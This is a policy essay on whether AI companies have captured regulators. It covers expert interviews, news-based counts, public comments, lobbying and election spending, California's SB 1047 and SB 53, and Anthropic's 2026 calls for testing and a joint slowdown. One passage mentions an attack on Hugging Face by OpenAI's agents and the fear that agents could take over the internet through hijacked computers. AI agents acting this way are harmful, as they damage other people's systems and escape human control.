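Proving that an industry caused a decision usually requires records such as internal emails and successive drafts of a rule. Investigators of the 737 MAX obtained such records only after two crashes. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, regards the Deepwater Horizon oil spill as another fairly clear case of capture, because the agency failed badly to protect the public and the companies had considerable influence over it. He finds capture harder to diagnose when an agency has merely adopted policies that the industry favours. With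 an existential risk, critics would have to make their case before a disaster, when the evidence is less certain.

To agree on whether a company has captured a regulator, people have to agree on what the public interest requires. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about what AI regulation should achieve, and the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the experts agreed much less on the other goals, which included innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness. Two people could therefore agree on everything a company did and still disagree about whether it had captured the regulator.

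### What AI policy experts reported in 2024

Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. Most were in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI.

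| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, including at private dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers or supply the computing power they need |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts or release only helpful ones |
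| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical or social prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence press coverage, which then influences officials |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies give money, or favours such as speaking invitations |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send more material than officials can assess |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies delay the work of bodies that set standards |

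Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were concerned about how much influence companies had. Their main fear was that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One of the three thought AI companies were not yet seeking such protection because their products were not yet commercially successful.

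That reason and some of the study's findings are now out of date. When the interviews took place, no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules made for general-purpose AI, so the experts had little to say about biased enforcement. The study counts how many interviews treated a channel as important, which may differ from how often companies used it or how well it worked. The list that the interviewer provided may have prompted some answers, and the researchers found some of the experts through people they knew. The study is most useful as a record of what well-placed observers worried about before many AI rules existed.

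### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for evidence of capture in news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms, ranging from bribery and lobbying to "playing victim", their term for public complaints about unfair rules. Two members of the team read each of 100 articles separately and noted which mechanisms it described. After discussing their disagreements, they settled on 249 instances.

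The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection that their experts had compiled because the articles concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, all held between 2023 and 2025. The researchers found at least one mechanism of capture in each of the 25 articles and in 64 of the 75 Reuters reports.

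Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that the experts had collected, but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. The movement of staff between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. Lobbying was almost certainly much more common than the Reuters figure suggests, because a routine meeting with an official is rarely news. Lawsuits are usually reported, and the search for Reuters reports favoured headlines with words such as "antitrust" and "rule". This may help to explain why broken or disputed laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour made up one of the largest categories.

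The two readers also found the mechanisms hard to identify consistently. Before discussing the articles, they had recorded the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100, some but not all of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same mechanisms for 35. They dropped any label they could not agree on. Discussion can correct oversights, but a different team using the same list might still have reached a noticeably different total.

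Many of the 249 instances would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test if they stood alone. A company can ignore copyright law without changing it, and a government that repeats an industry's argument, which the researchers count as a mechanism in itself, may have good reasons to agree with it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent or causes of capture. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers acknowledges that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. The count therefore cannot support their conclusion that policymakers should treat the situation as an emergency.

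A count like this can show that journalists have reported a wide range of tactics in several countries, and which arguments accompany them. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. Investigators could use the list of mechanisms to decide what to look for. But the count cannot show how many attempts went unreported, how many succeeded, or whether campaign groups and other industries behave in the same way. Reuters reports from early 2025 described about three mechanisms each, up from about two in the earlier periods, which could reflect more attempts at capture or just more coverage of them.

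### Are AI safety rules especially easy to capture?

Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI regulation is vulnerable to capture, for three reasons that Dickinson (2026) takes up in *Law Proofing the Future*. AI changes quickly, so a regulator must keep revising its rules, and companies can influence each revision. Developers know far more about AI than regulators do, so the regulator needs facts that only they can supply. And a few companies hold most of the resources, so they can organise as easily as the five in the example above.

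Dickinson, a law professor, concludes that lawmakers should rarely write new laws for a particular technology because they tend to protect the largest companies. He would rely mainly on general laws, such as those on fraud, contracts and injury. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns that companies could capture a central AI regulator without corruption, and adds that AI threatens other powerful groups, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry. The R Street Institute, a think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists who, in a well-known account of regulation, campaigned sincerely for limits on alcohol sales that also enriched bootleggers.

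Metcalf's three reasons explain why AI companies could have a lot of influence, but not what they will use it for. Speed, superior knowledge and money also help a company that wants no rules. A captured regulator may do nothing, or may write a rule and not enforce it. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use technical measures for safety and privacy partly to avoid regulation. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes the related complaint that most work on AI safety has been voluntary and led by industry, and has drawn governments closer to the companies.

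Dickinson's alternative is also weakest for the gravest risks. Courts can compensate people injured by faulty products, and the prospect of paying may make companies more careful. But neither compensation nor insurance is any use after human extinction, and even in a lesser disaster a company cannot pay more than it owns. General law may be adequate for many ordinary harms from AI, where judges can learn from each case.

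Critics who blame capture for a lack of regulation have to meet the same test as critics of a strict rule, because a legislature may fail to act when it is divided, busy or unconvinced by the evidence. Capture is harder to prove when no rule has been made, since there may be no drafts to compare and no final decision to challenge in court.

The two kinds of capture would also do different kinds of damage. A safety rule that shields large developers from competition could raise prices and concentrate power in a few companies, which would fight to keep the rule. Legislators could still repeal it, but they could not undo an existential catastrophe caused by a system that companies had persuaded them to leave unregulated.

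## How much influence have AI companies had on AI rules?

Capture is hard to prove without internal records, but some of companies' efforts to influence the government are public. US agencies usually publish the comments they receive on proposed rules, and companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. These records show how companies try to influence officials, but not whether they succeed. California's recent attempts to regulate frontier AI provide better evidence of whether they succeed, because the drafts of the bills, letters from several companies and the governor's reasons for his decisions are all public.

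### What businesses cite in their comments

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines comments on 40 US dockets, the files that an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. The dockets came from 10 agencies, and each concerned AI and led to an official response, such as a report or guidance. From 13,698 comments, the researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about 80% of which came from individuals. They also removed duplicates from letter-writing campaigns and files without readable text. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining 2,664 substantive comments, more than any other group.

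The researchers used an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, and tested it against 4,813 passages they had marked by hand. About 80% of what the model extracted matched their marking, and it found 81% to 90% of what they had marked. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites. They used fixed rules for most sources, and a second AI model and manual checks for the rest. Errors at this rate would bias the comparison only if the model missed more citations in some groups' comments than in others'.

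Longer comments tend to cite more sources, so the researchers adjusted for length. They estimated that a business comment of typical length would contain about four citations. At the same length, a trade association would include nearly seven, a government body between eight and nine, and a civil society group or university more than nine. These groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and only individuals cited fewer than businesses did.

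The difference was largest for academic research. Universities cited research articles at about 8 times the rate of businesses. The paper's chart shows 8.16 and its text 7.84, a small discrepancy compared with the margin of error, which runs from about 4.6 to 14.6. Businesses relied mainly on websites, a category that ranges from news stories to companies' technical reports.

Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Many of these associations represent the same businesses, so companies may be describing their own experience and leaving the legal case to their associations. The companies' own comments are therefore only part of industry's contribution.

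### Citing one's own work

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite themselves more than other commenters did, as food companies had done in public health consultations, but found no reliable difference. About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of these citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

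Universities had produced 40% of the research that businesses cited, and businesses only 16%. These figures contradict the paper's discussion section, which states that businesses "most often refer to their own research". When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it was preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% when universities cited theirs. That result rests on only 117 citations, and the paper presents it as a question for further study.

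Preprints were common in every group's comments and made up 42% of all the research cited. About 44% of the preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. AI researchers routinely publish preprints because the field moves quickly, so regulators would miss much of the recent evidence if they ignored them. But they have to judge the quality of preprints without help from peer reviewers, which is harder when the company that wants the rule also wrote the paper.

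### Why citations do not measure influence

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone do not appear to be a means of information capture, because businesses did not supply more technical evidence than anyone else. This is a weaker test of Wagner's theory than it seems, because Wagner was concerned about the volume of material and the study did not account for the length of comments. It also left out supporting documents attached to a comment, where a company might put hundreds of pages of technical detail. Still, only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, and many of the extra files were copies of the comment in another format, so commenters probably did not often flood these dockets with material.

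A comment can also be useful without citing anything. A developer that describes its unpublished test results may tell an agency more than a university that lists 30 papers. The study calls civil society groups "honest brokers" because they drew on many kinds of source, but a campaigner can cite laws, journals and news reports that all support the same conclusion. The researchers did not examine what each citation was used to argue, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell how it affected regulators. Many of the dockets have not led to a rule, so there is often no outcome to compare with the comments.

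Earlier research on other industries did examine outcomes. According to Tran and colleagues, the first studies, from around 2000, found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. Using more data, Susan Webb Yackee and other political scientists later found that agencies responded to the number and content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. In a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which companies can often afford to produce.

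More recent work suggests that agencies may only appear to respond to comments. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that when an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often discussed comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to protect their rules in court. A long official reply to a company may therefore mean that the agency expects a lawsuit. Together, these studies make it likely that businesses have more influence than other commenters, but they do not show how much more, or whether the same is true for AI.

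### Lobbying in Washington

Companies also lobby officials directly, and they are spending more on it. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, gives totals for four companies in the first half of 2026. The total below for Meta is the sum of the quarterly figures in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), which also describe what the companies lobbied on.

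| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $13.1 million | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Google | $6.5 million | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, workforce training |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | AI in education, tax, digital trade, copyright |
| Anthropic | $3.5 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, military purchasing |
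| OpenAI | $2.2 million | Copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing, privacy |

OpenAI's lobbying spending nearly doubled from a year earlier and Anthropic's nearly tripled, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. Meta spent the most, although it did not have the most at stake in frontier AI rules. It also has social media businesses to defend, and outsiders cannot tell how much of its total went on AI because the filings list subjects without dividing the money between them. The filings also do not show what the company asked for.

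Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the same quarter, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier.

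The exact amounts vary by source. Project On Government Oversight's percentage implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) add up to only $4.4 million. Issue One reports $5.3 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, in that quarter, while Axios reports $3.57 million for Google. The counts may differ in which subsidiaries and outside lobbying firms they include. All the counts show that the specialist AI companies are spending much more than they did in 2025.

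More spending does not necessarily mean more influence. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in each of the first two quarters, yet it was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took those models offline. Some of the increase in spending was probably a response to these conflicts. A company that already has officials' support may need to spend less.

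Lobbying totals also leave out other kinds of access. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, joined a White House advisory council on AI alongside Nvidia's chief executive and the investor Marc Andreessen. Members have a regular chance to influence which problems the government considers, and the policy experts interviewed in 2024 worried about this kind of influence most.

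### Election money on both sides

AI companies and their investors have put far more money into elections than into lobbying. Most of the election money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate. Some goes through nonprofits that do not have to name their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-linked political groups ahead of the November 2026 congressional elections.

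This total includes money from groups on opposing sides. One side is Leading the Future, a network of groups that favours rapid development and lighter regulation. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by April the network said it had raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending, later counted only $80.8 million in disclosed contributions to the network. The announced total may include pledges, or money given to an affiliated nonprofit that does not report its donors.

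The other side is Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports stronger AI safeguards and has several super PACs. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic has given it $40 million in two donations, the second in late July (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, New York Post, 2026).

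The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assembly member who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI safety. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* identifies Bores as Leading the Future's first target. Groups linked to Anthropic mounted a $10 million effort to support him, including $3 million that Public First Action gave to a super PAC. Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, who benefited from the attacks on Bores.

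Part of the industry was paying for the campaign of the losing candidate, who had regulated it, so his loss was not simply a victory for the industry. The result also does not prove that the attacks on him worked. Lasher might have won without them, and one race is not enough to separate the effect of money from that of local endorsements or the candidates themselves. Both networks have backed many winners elsewhere, but political groups often choose candidates who are likely to win anyway.

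The spending could still affect politicians who are never targeted. Legislators now know that sponsoring an AI bill may attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. They also know that another company may pay for their defence, but this gives companies a large role in the election whichever side wins. Nearly all the large sums come from people with a financial interest in AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's donations show that this is wrong.

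Johnson and Kimelman (2026) report in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that technology interests also spent tens of millions of dollars on state races in California that could decide the future of AI regulation there. California matters to them because most leading American AI companies are based in the state and its legislature has already passed two major bills on catastrophic risk.

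### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first of these bills, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Early drafts would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the attorney general seek penalties before any harm happened.

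Anthropic wrote to the legislature in July 2024 that it would support the bill if legislators removed the new agency and replaced most enforcement before a disaster with liability afterwards. The company argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best, so detailed state rules might lock in the wrong ones. In August, Wiener accepted several of its proposals. The amended bill dropped the agency and the perjury penalty for false statements to it. It also limited most civil penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this.

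Other companies still opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate risks to national security, and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Meta objected that developers who released models openly would be responsible for what other people did with them. Google, Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations also opposed the bill. But Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it.

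The legislature passed SB 1047 by large margins. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

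Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise on a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of a think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had co-founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, so she had a stake in the outcome. Yet the group's report, published in June 2025, went beyond the industry's objections. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders assess the companies' claims. It took no position on any particular bill.

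Wiener built much of this advice into a second bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It kept SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers and its requirement for a published safety plan, but several of the strongest duties had gone:

| Duty or penalty | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Required | Absent |
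| Being able to shut down a model fully | Required | Absent |
| Annual audit by an independent auditor | Required from 2026 | Absent |
| Identity checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | Required | Absent |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation involving a model that only just met its $100 million threshold, ten times the limit in SB 53. It would also have set a standard that the state could enforce even if a company disagreed with it, whereas SB 53 has each company write its own safety framework and lets the state fine it for not following that framework. The state therefore has less to enforce if a company's framework is vague or modest.

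SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. The attorney general can seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident, even if nobody has been hurt. After the amendments Anthropic requested, most fines under SB 1047 depended on harm or an imminent threat.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, saying that it wrote into law practices the leading companies already followed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they met comparable federal or European ones. The final law included a much narrower version of this, which lets the state accept some federal standards for reporting incidents.

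### Was this capture?

If we assume that the public interest lies in reducing the chance of a catastrophe at a reasonable cost, Carpenter and Moss's test gives a different result for each stage of the California legislation.

The August 2024 amendments offer the best evidence that a company caused a change. Anthropic asked for specific changes in writing, the legislature made several of them within weeks, and Wiener publicly credited the company. It is less clear whether those changes harmed the public. Anthropic had a reasonable argument that officials could not yet write good technical rules, and Wiener may have thought the changes would help the bill survive. But liability after the event cannot remedy an existential catastrophe, so for the gravest risks the amendments probably did move the bill away from the public interest. For lesser disasters, such as a costly cyberattack, they may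 have been an improvement.

By contrast, Newsom's veto clearly stopped a set of protections from becoming law, but companies were not the only ones who wanted the veto. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him to veto the bill, and some academics feared that it would harm open research. Newsom's stated reasons also differed from the companies' main complaints. OpenAI and Meta wanted fewer obligations, while Newsom wrote that the bill might overlook dangerous smaller models.

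SB 53 casts some doubt on that explanation. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company with a dangerous specialised model would escape those duties, just as Newsom had feared under SB 1047. If coverage had been his main concern, he should have objected to SB 53 too. The bill's lighter burden on companies could plausibly explain why he accepted it, and so could the expert report, which gave him an independent reason to prefer disclosure.

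The removal of independent audits is the hardest change to justify on public interest grounds. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement that September. The governor's experts had favoured outside assessment. Anthropic had objected that detailed rules require the state to decide in advance which safety practices are best, but audits do not require this. Audits would have cost the companies money and exposed them to embarrassing findings, so the companies had a motive to oppose the requirement. To prove that they caused its removal, one would also need to show who asked legislators to take it out, and that legislators would otherwise have kept it.

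## What should be inferred when a company asks to be regulated?

Companies that lobbied over California's AI bills mostly wanted lighter obligations. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for heavier ones, and then proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together. Some people saw this as a warning from an insider, while others saw a market leader trying to lock in its position. A request's likely cost to the company and the company's other behaviour can help show which interpretation is right, but the wording of the request cannot settle it.

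### From mandatory testing to a joint slowdown

On 10 June 2026, Amodei called for the US government to have the power to stop companies like his from releasing dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft and uses the Federal Aviation Administration as its example of a regulator. Under his proposal, an outside tester, either a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorised and inspected, would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable.

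This went well beyond the disclosure laws Anthropic had backed in 2025. Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might well have missed them. He thought the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had since put the danger beyond doubt.

By the end of June, Anthropic had also raised the idea of a pause. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the company's research institute wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or temporarily stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

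On 12 September, Amodei (2026) turned this into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI development, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build more capable successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

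He proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments, which would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Training would continue, but companies would take long enough to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, whatever its rivals did.

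### How rivals and the government responded

Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the call (Bates, *'Dario is right'*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips that most AI companies need, dismissed the risks as overblown.

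Altman said that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, but that companies did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before starting, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Within days he was also "confident" that the industry could police AI safety, The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI boss ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety* (2026).

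President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would help China. He called the companies' concerns a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice President JD Vance accepted that AI carried risks, but said so many companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser until March and still chaired his council on science and technology, made the most detailed accusation. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but stop asking for anything in return. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and of seeking an approval process that would replace product liability, the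 duty to pay for harm done by a faulty product. Sacks called this a bid for regulatory capture.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. The commission is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. By 21 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI faced a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the claim that this could harm paying subscribers.

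Trump then offered the companies a non-binding agreement. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also used the occasion to back faster data centre construction. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

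In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow down together. The administration likened the exemption to a moat that keeps competitors out.

In November, Amodei returned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, one of several voluntary steps in this direction.

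### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

The request for government help has an innocent explanation, because US antitrust law makes a joint slowdown risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing a justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example of these, and a joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

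Felstead, a lawyer who works on AI policy, finds that the legal risk depends on how a pause is arranged. He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement, although one company's failed test still limits what another can sell. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. Features such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

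Judges may not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding for their work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat a catastrophic risk to outsiders differently, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

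Sacks's advice that a company slow down on its own avoids the legal problem, but it may achieve little, since a less careful company could take the lead. An open letter in 2023 asked every AI company to pause for six months, and none did.

Much safety work does not involve a pause, though. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing, shared information and pooled resources, none of which requires anyone to withhold a product. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests, and he describes several existing routes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

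Few antitrust specialists seem to want a special exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a small survey of experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most opposed one but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. For instance, companies could ask the Department of Justice to review a plan before carrying it out. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

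Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of dangerous ability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Under a broad exemption, the companies could decide among themselves how long to slow down and who had to join, but a law would leave those decisions to legislators. Amodei's November principles ask for a law, so the cartel charge fits them less well than it fits the broad exemption that companies reportedly sought in October.

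### How a company can profit from strict rules

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983 how a company can gain by raising its rivals' costs. Suppose a rule requires every AI company to have an annual audit that costs $20 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. The smaller company might have to raise its prices or close. The larger one would gain from the rule if the customers who switched to it brought in more than $20 million a year in extra profit.

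The columnist Erick Erickson applies this argument to Anthropic in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). He thinks Meta has the most to lose, because it gives away models that trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics.

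The argument is weaker where a rule exempts small companies. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its main duties, and Amodei's June proposal covers only models above a threshold of computing power, so a startup below it would have no compliance costs. But the rule could still burden a mid-sized competitor just above the threshold. A developer of open models would face a particular difficulty because it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

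A joint slowdown could also save the leading companies money. Each spends heavily on its next model partly because it expects the others to do the same, so if they all slowed down, each could spend less without losing customers to the rest. Amodei described coordinated pacing as giving developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but it also makes his proposal weaker evidence of danger, because a joint slowdown would cost Anthropic less than slowing down alone.

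The economist Bruce Yandle used the story of Baptists and bootleggers in 1983 to explain why rules of this kind attract support. A ban on Sunday alcohol sales closed the bootleggers' legal competitors one day a week, and the Baptists' moral case gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban.

Yandle's account allows that the Baptists were sincere and that alcohol was harmful. DuPont supported limits on CFCs while expecting to sell the substitutes, and the limits were still good policy. At Anthropic, it is hard to tell the Baptists from the bootleggers, because the same executives are responsible for the company's safety mission and for selling its product.

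### Karpf's objection

The writer Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei probably means what he says but objects to letting him set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that all the September proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei gave as a precedent for embedded evaluators, have power because the government requires banks to admit them. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

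Karpf and Sacks therefore share a suspicion but draw opposite conclusions from it. Sacks wants the government to leave the companies alone, while Karpf wants it to enforce existing law more aggressively and write its own rules. Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, since the June proposal would let the government block a release. But his main point still holds. Amodei could be right about the danger and still design a remedy that happens to suit his company.

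### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

Some critics think companies benefit from talk of existential risk, whatever rules result. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues that it diverts attention from other problems with AI. A company might well prefer a debate about future superintelligence to an investigation of how it uses people's data today. In the September accord, the companies promised audits and the government imposed no legal duty, which may fit Yew and Judge's complaint that companies offer safety measures in place of regulation.

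These arguments concern the warnings' effects, which can be bad even if the warnings are true. They also assume that attention to one danger reduces attention to others. That must sometimes happen when a legislature has limited time, but public alarm about one kind of harm can also make politicians more willing to regulate others. To show that warnings about extinction have diverted attention, a critic would need an example of legislators dropping a rule on present harms in order to discuss extinction.

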